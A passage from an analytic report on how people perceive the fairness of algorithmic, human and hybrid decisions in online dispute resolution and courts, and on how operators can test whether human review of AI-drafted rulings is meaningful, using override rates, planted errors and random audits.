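*Can computers be fair?* (Sela, 2018) applies these ideas to online disputes and compares software with human neutrals in both mediation and arbitration. Separating the two roles is sensible because only an arbitrator can impose a result. A good rating for software as a mediator is therefore weak evidence about how parties would rate it as an arbitrator.

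### Why winners and losers need separate results

People who win tend to think well of the process, so a fairness score can rise just because more of the respondents won. Here is an invented marketplace that moves its refund claims from staff to software:

| | Staff decide | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who win | 50% | 80% |
| Winners who call the process fair | 90% | 85% |
| Losers who call the process fair | 40% | 30% |
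| All buyers who call the process fair | 65% | 74% |

Winners and losers both rate the software lower, but the overall score rises by nine points because the software pays out more often. eBay found it could also raise satisfaction by granting more refunds. The table does not include the sellers who fund these extra refunds.

Splitting the results into winners and losers is necessary but doesn't fully solve the problem. Of every 100 buyers, 50 lost when staff decided and 20 lose when the software does. Those 20 probably have the weakest claims, so they may be harder to please than the 50 who lost under the staff. A clean comparison needs the same people to lose for the same reasons under both processes. Researchers can arrange this by inventing both the case and its result.

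### The same loss from a human and an algorithm

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) measured perceived fairness among 1,710 American adults in September 2020. Each participant read one of three stories about a man, who lost in all of them. In the first, he had bought a $2,500 camera online, found a smudge on the lens and gone to arbitration because the purchase terms required it. In the second, a court refused him bail on a drugs charge. In the third, he got the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died during his robbery.

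The researchers randomly varied three other things: whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether it was possible to understand how the decision was made. The stories described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average. The gap was not reliably different across the three cases, but the overall level was. These averages follow from the published regression:

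| Imagined case | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 |

Participants thought the procedure was fairer when an algorithm gave a bank robber the maximum sentence than when a human arbitrator refused a customer a refund for a camera. This is most likely because many of them thought the customer deserved his money, though they may also have disliked the retailer's arbitration clause. The stories differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but the type of case clearly mattered more than the type of decision-maker. Comparing the fairness scores of two ODR systems with different caseloads is therefore close to useless.

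The consumer case is the most relevant here, and its low scores suggest that people won't necessarily find automation harmless just because the sums are small.

### Adding a hearing or an understandable decision

In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail scenario with 5,086 people, enough to test whether hearings and clarity make an algorithm seem fairer by as much as they do a human judge. This time, the gap in perceived fairness between the judge and the algorithm was 0.58 points.

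| Feature of the process | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Decision hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Decision easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 |

A hearing or an understandable decision alone made up a little under half of the algorithm's disadvantage. If the two effects add together, an algorithm with both would score about 4.4, roughly level with a human judge who offers neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting".

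The offset works only if the human process stays the same. If a human judge also held a hearing and gave an understandable decision, the judge would score about 5.1 on the same assumption, and the gap would be just as wide as before. Whether a designer can claim to have closed the gap therefore depends on which human process the software replaces. Software can easily match marketplace staff who rule from a file in two minutes, but British Columbia's tribunal members, who give reasons and can hold a video hearing, are much harder to match.

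In the larger experiment, a hearing added 0.23 points to the algorithm's score and clarity added 0.26, which is effectively a tie. In the smaller one, clarity added more. These results do not support what the National Center for State Courts (2023) told American courts, that a hearing may do more than clarity to make people accept an algorithm's decision. A court that can't afford hearings therefore has no reason to consider clear decisions second best.

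Both treatments were rather thin. In the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that the algorithm could judge his credibility and emotions. For the "understandable" decision, they read that the reasoning followed a flowchart anyone could check, but they did not see the flowchart. About one in five participants also did not correctly recall whether John had a hearing, so the measured effect of a hearing is probably too small. The American Arbitration Association lets parties correct the AI's summaries, which gives them a different kind of voice and may or may not have a similar effect.

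The participants also rated the decision-maker's accuracy and thoroughness, how well it understood John, and whether John would have felt heard. Ratings of accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than the other two ratings did. This is encouraging for software developers, who can measure and publish accuracy. But participants rated fairness first, so some may have marked the algorithm down for accuracy because they already disliked it. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to give randomly chosen participants real accuracy figures and see whether the gap closes.

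### When an explanation discourages appeals

These experiments took place before ChatGPT was released, when few participants would have had a conversation with an AI system. In a newer study, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

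According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale when participants received an explanation. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The headline overstates these results, because 4 is the middle of the scale, so participants went from distrust to near neutral when given an explanation.

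Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. The study apparently had no group whose case a judge decided without AI, so it can't show that explanations matter more when AI is involved. In the bail experiment, clarity helped human judges about as much as it helped AI judges. The finding about respect doesn't contradict the earlier one about accuracy, since Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia did not ask about respect.

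Explanations also made people less inclined to appeal. Their stated intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. The press release presents this as a benefit, which it is when the decision is correct, but fewer appeals against wrong decisions leave more errors uncorrected. The lamp buyer might well accept a courteous paragraph about how the system weighs delivery records. If she were told instead that the software had relied on the delivery scan and had not examined the photograph, she would know exactly what to challenge.

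*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) ties the right to an explanation to the value of being able to contest a decision. An operator can test whether its explanations help parties do this by giving a detailed explanation to a random half of losing parties and having independent reviewers, who don't know which parties received one, judge whether each decision was correct. A good explanation lowers the appeal rate for correct decisions and raises it for wrong ones. If it lowers both rates equally, it makes parties feel better without helping them recognize wrong decisions.

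### Which part of the work software does

People object to some uses of software more than others. In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) asked about four stages of a judge's work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Respondents generally saw algorithms as fairest when used to gather information. British Columbia and Singapore divide the work in roughly this way, with software gathering information.

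Public comfort is a poor guide to where the risks are, though, because parties may see a tool as merely clerical even when it leaves out the photograph. The survey was also exploratory and asked for opinions about stages in general rather than reactions to a ruling.

In experiments by Yalcin and colleagues, trust in an algorithmic judge was especially low for emotionally complicated cases, compared with technically complicated or simple ones. A dispute over a late parcel therefore seems suitable for an algorithm to decide. But low-value disputes can also be emotionally complicated, such as a €200 dispute between former flatmates over a deposit.

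### Does a signature make a process seem fair?

The most important result for anyone building a hybrid system comes from *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others.

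Adding a human removed the gap in perceived fairness, even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this allows "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

An employee who spends two minutes on each claim can sign off the marketplace's 1,000 monthly claims in about 33 hours, while reading them properly takes 250. If the parties rate both processes as equally fair, a manager judged on the fairness score will pay for the 33 hours, and the buyers with green doors in their photographs will keep losing.

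Earlier studies mostly agree that people rate a process as fairer when a human has the final say. In *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) found that people rated automated recommendations with a human making the final decision about as fair as decisions made mainly by humans. Studies agree less on how much the human has to do. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) studied public decisions such as school admissions and found that fairness ratings were highest when a person was closely involved. So people may care how thoroughly a human reviews the case in some settings, or when the description makes the review vivid enough.

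Each participant in the 2026 experiments judged only one version, so someone who read that a judge made a brief review had nothing to compare it with and may have assumed that brief reviews are normal. A party who learns afterwards that the arbitrator spent two minutes on her case, while her opponent's lawyer spent two weeks, may find the review less fair. Having human arbitrators did not protect e-Court once critics began asking how much those arbitrators checked.

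The average also hides differences between groups. The human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. An operator that reports a single score could wrongly conclude that a human sign-off reassures everyone. The users who remain unconvinced might be judging the value of a brief review more accurately than the others.

A high fairness score therefore isn't evidence that the reviewer did any work, though a light review may still have value.

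### Whether trust in AI grows with use

People who run arbitrations have also been surveyed about AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey with Jus Mundi, a legal-research company, in which professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. Both organisations sell AI tools, so they benefit from the claim that trust grows with experience. The survey compared users with non-users at a single point in time, so it does not show that trust grew.

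The same result could appear even if using AI never changed anyone's trust in it. Suppose that half of 1,000 arbitration professionals trust AI, and that 80 per cent of them use it regularly, compared with 20 per cent of the sceptics. There would be 500 users, of whom 400 trust AI, and 500 non-users, of whom 100 do. A survey would therefore find trust at 80 per cent among users and 20 per cent among non-users.

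Bad experiences can further widen the difference between users and non-users. If an arbitrator stops using a tool because it cited a nonexistent case, her distrust then counts as the attitude of someone without experience. Firms that require their lawyers to use AI also complicate the comparison, because they may choose better tools and train people to use them.

Some trust may still come from use, because people who try a tool find out what it does well. To measure how much, the association could ask for volunteers from its roster of arbitrators, offer a random half free access and training now and the rest the same in six months, and question everyone before and after. The comparison should include everyone in both groups, whether or not they kept using the tool, because dropping disappointed users would bring back the original problem.

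In an older survey, the National Academy of Arbitrators (2025) questioned 219 of its members in late 2024 and found low use of generative AI, ethical concerns and some interest in using it for summaries. Only 13 per cent used AI tools, according to the Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*. That is fewer than 30 people, too small and unusual a group to show much about how experience affects trust. The figure is also two years old, and use has probably risen since.

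More trust among professionals may not help the parties either, since it may increase automation bias. The survey would be more informative if respondents also reviewed a few drafts containing known mistakes, so that researchers could compare their trust with how many of the mistakes they caught.

### Imagined cases, real disputes and actual choices

Nearly all of the experiments asked people to imagine a case or to judge somebody else's. This let researchers change one feature and hold everything else fixed, so their evidence that people rate algorithms as less fair is reasonably strong. It is much less certain that real parties would react to the same degree, because these participants had lost nothing. Someone who has lost $2,500 may care so much about the result that the decision-maker hardly matters, or may be angrier at having lost to a machine.

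British Columbia's tribunal and England's online claims service both survey real parties and publish satisfaction scores, but neither uses software to rule on contested claims, so the scores can't be used to compare human and automated decisions. There appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigned real parties in small claims or marketplace disputes to human, automated or hybrid processes and then asked them to rate the process.

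People's choices about whether to use a process can reveal reservations that their ratings of it miss. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, reported in March that lawyers were excited about the tool but that many were reluctant to be the first to use it. In a survey, those lawyers could truthfully have said they welcomed AI in arbitration. Their reluctance may have little to do with fairness, however, since a lawyer who sends a client's dispute to an untested process will be blamed if it goes badly.

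Parties may choose a process without approving of it. If 70 per cent of buyers pick an instant software ruling over a person who will answer in five days, they may only want their money quickly. A marketplace can separate the desire for speed from a preference for software by randomly varying the wait for a person, from none to several days. If 40 per cent choose software when both rulings are immediate, and 70 per cent do when the person takes five days, then 30 in every 100 buyers choose software because of the wait. The 40 per cent is the better measure of who prefers software to a person, though even these buyers may simply expect it to be more generous.

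### A survey that separates the result, the explanation and the signature

A marketplace could run the missing experiment on disputes that are small and easy to reverse. It would take four steps.

1. **Assign the process at random.** Software rules alone in one group of disputes and a person rules alone in another. In the remaining two groups software proposes a ruling and a person decides, after a two-minute check in one and a full reading of the file in the other. Every notice tells the parties truthfully who decided and how much the person did.
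2. **Vary the explanation separately.** Half of each group gets a short standard notice. The other half gets one that lists the evidence behind the ruling and any evidence the decision-maker did not examine.
3. **Ask before and after the result.** Once the evidence is in, the parties rate voice and respect so far. With the result, they rate all four parts and overall fairness on a seven-point scale. Ratings from before the ruling can't depend on who won.
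4. **Find disputes with the same winner.** After the parties have answered, the marketplace runs the software on every file and has a fresh member of staff rule on it without seeing any earlier decision. The main comparison uses only disputes in which these two rulings agree, because the parties would very probably have had the same result under any of the four processes. The marketplace re-examines the others and corrects any mistakes it finds.

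The fourth step deals with the problem in the invented refund figures, where the software changed who was in the losing group. It lets researchers compare losing parties under one process with similar losing parties under another. The excluded disputes still matter for the explanation test, because many of the wrong decisions will be among them.

The number of replies needed depends on how much individual ratings vary. The bail experiment's results imply a standard deviation, *s*, of about 1.77 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points between two processes, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the marketplace needs this many replies in each group:

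n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

For a difference of 0.3 points, about half the gap in that experiment, *n* is roughly 550. The marketplace therefore needs responses from about 550 losing parties in each of the four processes, or about 2,200 in total, and from a similar number of winners.

Getting enough responses from losing parties by email could be difficult. At the 4 to 5 per cent response rate of British Columbia's tribunal, the marketplace would have to invite about 12,500 losing parties per process. It would do better to ask the overall fairness question on the page that shows the result, and to publish the response rates of winners and losers in each group. If angry losers skip the question more often when software has decided, the survey will overstate how fair parties find the software.

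The marketplace should also record who appeals, who pays without being chased and who chooses the same process next time. A buyer may rate the two-minute check six out of seven for fairness, but appeal as soon as she learns from the notice that nobody opened the photograph.

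## Testing whether human review is meaningful

A two-minute check by a person may make a process seem fair, but under European law the result may still not count as a human decision. Several laws now depend on whether a person had a real part in a decision, but they contain little guidance on how to determine this.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO), quotes this wording. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. An €80 refund may be too small to count as significant, but closing a seller's account probably does count.

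Operators may be tempted to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency only calculated a score, and a lender refused the loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a software recommendation on who should win a dispute may itself be an automated decision if staff nearly always follow it.

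Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding internal complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the European Commission, Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, asked how the Commission enforces this. He cited a report by the campaign group HateAid, which found that 24 per cent of its internal complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. The fall could reflect more automated rejections or weaker complaints.

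The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The people overseeing such a system will have to understand its limits, be able to override it and stay alert to automation bias. These rules were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

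The UK has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* generally lets software make significant decisions if the organisation informs the person affected, hears their side, and lets them contest the result and get a human to intervene. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* dates the change to 5 February 2026 and describes it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The safeguards apply if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The law firm Hogan Lovells distinguishes this involvement from intervention afterwards. For example, an arbitrator who reviews a draft award is involved in the decision, while an employee who opens a case file on appeal is intervening.

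These laws differ in scope, but together they support the four conditions for meaningful human involvement: authority, information, competence and time. The most detailed version is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where "ADM" means automated decision-making. The reviewer should consider the data behind the decision, have the discretion to alter it, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. She must review every case before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record what she did. Neither the ICO nor the EU laws set a minimum time for the review.

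The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, and a statutory code was due to follow, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Practice falls some way short of the guidance. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision-support, but the regulator's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement.

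### How well reviewers catch errors

The most relevant recent experiment concerns default judgments. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year in debt cases to staff, who spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused 4 per cent outright, for example because the debt was too old, and reduced the sum in 10 per cent. In 32 per cent, it should have required the creditor to correct the paperwork first.

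The researchers built an assistant that checks a file against seven legal requirements and links each recommendation to the passage it is based on. They trained 66 law students and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each case. Students who saw the recommendations judged about 94 per cent of requirements correctly, against 88 per cent for those who did not, and were 26 per cent faster. The students with recommendations caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but followed some that unaided students avoided.

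The evidence on serious defects is weak because each group made only 11 reviews of cases that the court should have refused. Assisted students rejected the case in nine of those reviews (82 per cent) and unaided students in eight (73 per cent). The result for inflated claims is stronger, at 17 of 18 for assisted students and 11 of 18 for unaided students. But the assistant alone was right on that requirement slightly more often than the students who used it (93 per cent against 91 per cent), so the students may have overruled a few correct recommendations.

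Both groups had a checklist and more time than court staff. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment. A real court might therefore get some of the benefit of "AI assistance" by giving staff a checklist and six more minutes.

The students saw each recommendation before they had formed their own view. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether that order matters. They asked 150 laypeople to judge three defendants from witness testimony, with help from a fictitious AI that contradicted the testimony in one case. In that case, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged after seeing it. But when the first group then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their judgments,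 only 43 per cent were right.

Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. The AI's advice also helped when it was correct. Among those who saw it first, 63 per cent got both of the other cases right, compared with 35 per cent of those who judged first. Hiding the advice therefore loses this benefit, which is larger when the software is usually right.

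Expertise does not seem to remove this effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first assessment, whether or not this improved the answer. The effect appeared stronger under time pressure.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive risk scores about defendants, reports that judges often override the scores and finds no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates did not change significantly. Over-reliance may be more of a problem with draft awards, however, because a draft needs only a signature, while a judge with a risk score still has to write the decision.

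A much larger trial in Pakistan gave some of 1,559 judges a custom legal assistant. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) estimates that districts with a typical share of judges who had both the tool and training to use it resolved 6.3 per cent more cases. Appeals fell slightly and the judges' writing improved slightly. The trial is good evidence about output, but neither appeals nor writing quality shows whether judges noticed the tool's mistakes.

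No published experiment appears to test whether arbitrators catch errors in AI-drafted awards. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that the most important figure for any legal AI tool is how often its users catch incorrect output, and that nobody has measured it properly. Most known failures came to light because a party complained, as in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and other errors.

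### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He claims that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the rules assume, and that the rules let agencies feel justified in adopting faulty or controversial software and blame the employee who approved its output when something goes wrong. He would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system.

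Chen and colleagues' warning about "human-washing" supports his claim about legitimacy. On ability, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises research in which people deferred too much to software even though they had formal authority over it.

The claim about ability is easier to dispute. The judges in *Man and machine* did not defer blindly, and the Los Angeles students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, probably because they could click through to the evidence. It would also be unfair to demand proof only from the hybrid system and not from the process it replaces, since a court that grants all 92 requests in a sample is not providing careful human judgment either.

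A defender of oversight could add that a reviewer who catches six errors in ten still spares six people a wrong decision. Green could fairly reply that nobody knows the catch rate until someone measures it. His demand for evidence in advance is the strongest part of his argument, and an operator can meet much of it with the five checks below. He also asks whether software should be used for these decisions at all, which the checks would not settle.

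### The override rate

Suppose the marketplace from the lamp dispute has AI draft a ruling for the buyer or the seller on each of its 1,000 monthly claims. An employee then approves or reverses each draft. The marketplace doesn't know it, but 10 per cent of the drafts are wrong. Its reviewers reverse 60 per cent of the wrong drafts, but they also reverse 2 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Drafts | Reversed by the reviewer | Wrong after review |
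|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Correct drafts | 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 78 | 58 |

The override rate is 7.8 per cent and the final error rate is 5.8 per cent. Let *d* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *s* the share of correct drafts that they spoil:

override rate = d × c + (1 − d) × s

final error rate = d × (1 − c) + (1 − d) × s

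Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives:

final error rate = d + override rate − 2 × d × c

The marketplace's own records contain only the override rate. Without *d* and *c*, it cannot work out the final error rate, and very different systems can have the same override rate:

| Drafts wrong | Errors caught | Correct drafts spoiled | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
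| 7.8% | 100% | 0% | 7.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 35% | 1% | 7.8% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 16.2% |

In the last row, the reviewer reverses 78 files at random. That would be worse than having no reviewer, but a manager who looked only at the override rate might conclude that the reviewer was thinking independently.

An override rate close to zero justifies a closer look. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with a prison risk tool only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the regulator's warning that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they made a genuine assessment, their decisions may count as solely automated. The regulator also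 wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the system. In practice, a marketplace penalises overrides if it gives bonuses for speed and requires a written explanation only for reversals.

### Planted errors

To estimate *c*, the marketplace can mix drafts with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work. It takes closed files whose correct result it has carefully established, introduces errors into the drafts, and counts how many the reviewers notice. Reviewers should know that the marketplace does this, but not which files it has altered. The system must also intercept these rulings before they reach anyone.

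The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as a false citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing fact. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the draft points to them. In the lamp case, changing the delivery date would be an easy test. A harder and more useful test would be a draft that accurately reports the "delivered" scan but omits the photograph. If the marketplace plants only wrong dates, it will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

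A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. In the invented marketplace, the final error rate could then be from 4.0 to 7.9 per cent, even if *d* and *s* were known exactly. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow the range for *c* to about 53–67 per cent. The marketplace can plant 200 errors over several months, provided the drafting software doesn't change in the meantime.

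The test also needs correct drafts with known answers, to estimate *s*, the share of correct drafts that reviewers spoil. If reviewers spoil 6 of 300, the estimate is 2 per cent, with a range of about 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. In a month with 900 correct drafts, even this narrow range means that anywhere from 8 to 39 people would lose because of the review.

### Decisions made before seeing the draft

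Planted errors show whether reviewers notice a mistake. The marketplace can measure how much the draft influences reviewers by giving them one random set of files with the draft and another without it. This would also test a claim like eBay's, that its staff would reach the same outcome as its algorithm.

Suppose reviewers who cannot see the draft disagree with it in 15 per cent of cases, while those who can see it reverse 7.8 per cent. Showing the draft then removes about half of the disagreement. Some of this effect may be useful, because seeing the draft may prevent some mistakes, as the AI's correct advice did for Agudo's participants. To check, the marketplace should have a senior panel rule on the disputed files without knowing which answer came from the software. If the panel mostly sides with the reviewers who did not see the draft, showing it is suppressing good objections.

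Some operators may want to make this step permanent, so that every reviewer rules before seeing the draft. Agudo's results suggest that this isn't enough, since many people who had been right changed their answer once they saw the AI's. It would be safer to lock the reviewer's first ruling and send any disagreement to a second person, who sees the file but neither answer. At 15 minutes a file, second readings of the 150 disagreements would take 37.5 hours a month, on top of 250 hours for the first readings. A marketplace that finds this too expensive could limit it to account closures and other decisions that are hard to reverse.

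### Time per case

Time records are easy to collect, and they can show that a review was too short to be proper, but not that a longer one was adequate. The files in Los Angeles averaged about 55 pages, so a reviewer who spends four minutes on a file has a little over four seconds a page. That is enough time to look for a signature but not to trace who has owned a debt. The research assistants who audited the same files took an average of 14.1 minutes per file.

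A faster review isn't always worse. The assisted students in Los Angeles were both faster and more accurate, because the citations took them straight to the right page. An operator should therefore avoid setting a single minimum time, which reviewers can meet by leaving a window open. The operator can learn more from which exhibits reviewers opened and in what order. If a reviewer approved a disputed delivery claim in 40 seconds without opening the photograph, the problem is clear without statistical analysis.

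*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares the minutes saved with the errors let through by calculating how harmful an error must be before the faster process is no longer worthwhile. Suppose the marketplace cuts its review from 15 minutes to two, and reviewers now catch only 20 of the 100 wrong drafts while still making 18 correct ones wrong. The marketplace saves 13,000 minutes a month and issues 40 more wrong rulings. That is 325 minutes saved for each additional wrong ruling, so the quick review is worthwhile if a wrong ruling does less harm than losing about five and a half hours of staff time.

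It may well cost less than that for an €80 lamp, at least to the marketplace. But the quick review is still poor value, because it takes 33 hours a month and reduces wrong rulings only from 100 to 98. The marketplace would do almost as well if it issued the drafts unreviewed, said so, and spent the 33 hours on appeals.

### A random audit of cases nobody appealed

The last check is to audit a random sample of uncontested rulings, like the sample that would reveal Content ID's hidden errors. Suppose parties appeal 20 of the 1,000 rulings, and the marketplace corrects the eight that were wrong. That leaves 50 wrong rulings among the 980 that nobody appealed, an error rate of about 5.1 per cent. If auditors examine 300 of these at random, they should expect to find about 15 errors, from which they would estimate a rate between 3 and 8 per cent.

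A clean audit would be good news, but not proof of perfection. The highest error rate still compatible with no errors in *n* cases, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a check finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases checked gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. For 300 cases this is about 1 per cent, so nearly ten of the 980 rulings could still be wrong.

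The auditors should read the file without seeing the draft, the ruling or the reviewer's notes, or automation bias will affect the audit too. They will also make mistakes. In Los Angeles, pairs of trained readers agreed on 88 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the requirement, so Worledge and colleagues used the majority answer of three readers. If two careful auditors would disagree on 5 per cent of files, a single auditor cannot measure an error rate of 1 per cent. At the least, a second auditor should check every error the first reports and read some of the files the first passed.

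A marketplace can use software to flag suspicious files and find more mistakes to correct, but it should estimate its error rate from the random sample, because software can miss some kinds of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checks in the US food-assistance programme, using an AI that could detect only certain kinds of error. Even when the AI flagged every error of those kinds, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate, while adding ordinary review brought 27.

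Auditing some decisions in this way does not make the others human decisions. The ICO regards ad hoc spot checks as insufficient for meaningful involvement because they leave some decisions unchecked. An operator that relies on human involvement for legal reasons therefore needs a reviewer in every case, as well as an audit to test whether those reviewers are effective.

### When errors become rare

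Drafts will probably improve, which can make review harder. A reviewer who finds an error in every tenth file has a reason to keep looking, but if only one draft in 200 is wrong, she may approve files for a week without finding an error. In laboratory searches, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Lijo's model suggests that less checking can even be rational. It assumes that the chance of finding an error rises with the minutes spent looking, quickly at first and then more slowly. A reviewer who knows the error rate stops when another minute of checking costs more than the errors it is likely to prevent. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and costs 600 minutes if it escapes. The model then implies:

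| Drafts wrong | Minutes of checking | Share of errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |

In the model, better drafts save the reviewer time, but the same number of errors reach the parties until the drafts are so good that the reviewer stops checking. Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the AI reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of documents instead of none.

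The cost of an escaped error is the most problematic number in the model for a marketplace, because the buyer bears most of it. If the marketplace counts only the eight wrong rulings that lead to appeals, it will want its reviewers to stop checking much too early.

Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts. Review reduces errors overall only when d × c is greater than (1 − d) × s. With the invented marketplace's figures, this requires more than about 3.2 per cent of drafts to be wrong. If the drafts improve until only 1 per cent are wrong and the reviewers behave as before, they correct six errors in every 1,000 drafts and introduce about 20, which raises the error rate from 1 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

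Human review could stop improving legal decisions sooner than many lawyers expect. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a hypothetical case, previously used to test 61 US federal judges, about which state's law applied to a car accident. Some of the judges departed from the correct legal answer, while GPT-5 made no errors. A reviewer of error-free drafts could only leave them unchanged or make them worse. But real disputes involve missing exhibits and contested facts, so this result doesn't mean that a claim over a lamp needs no reviewer.

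Where the law requires a person in every decision, the operator cannot drop the review, but it can make bad reversals less likely. If a second reader had to approve each reversal, and blocked half of the mistaken ones without blocking any good ones, the break-even point would fall from 3.2 to about 1.6 per cent. Planting errors also gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. In a month with ten real errors, adding 20 planted ones triples the number they can find.

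### Which corrections to feed back

Developers may want to use the reviewers' decisions to improve the software. In the hypothetical month, 18 of the 78 reversals (23 per cent) replaced a correct ruling with a wrong one, and 40 of the 922 approved drafts were wrong. A model trained on all 1,000 decisions would learn both the reviewers' mistakes and the software's mistakes that they approved. Worledge and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling their cases afresh instead of using the court's past decisions, which might have trained a system to grant everything.

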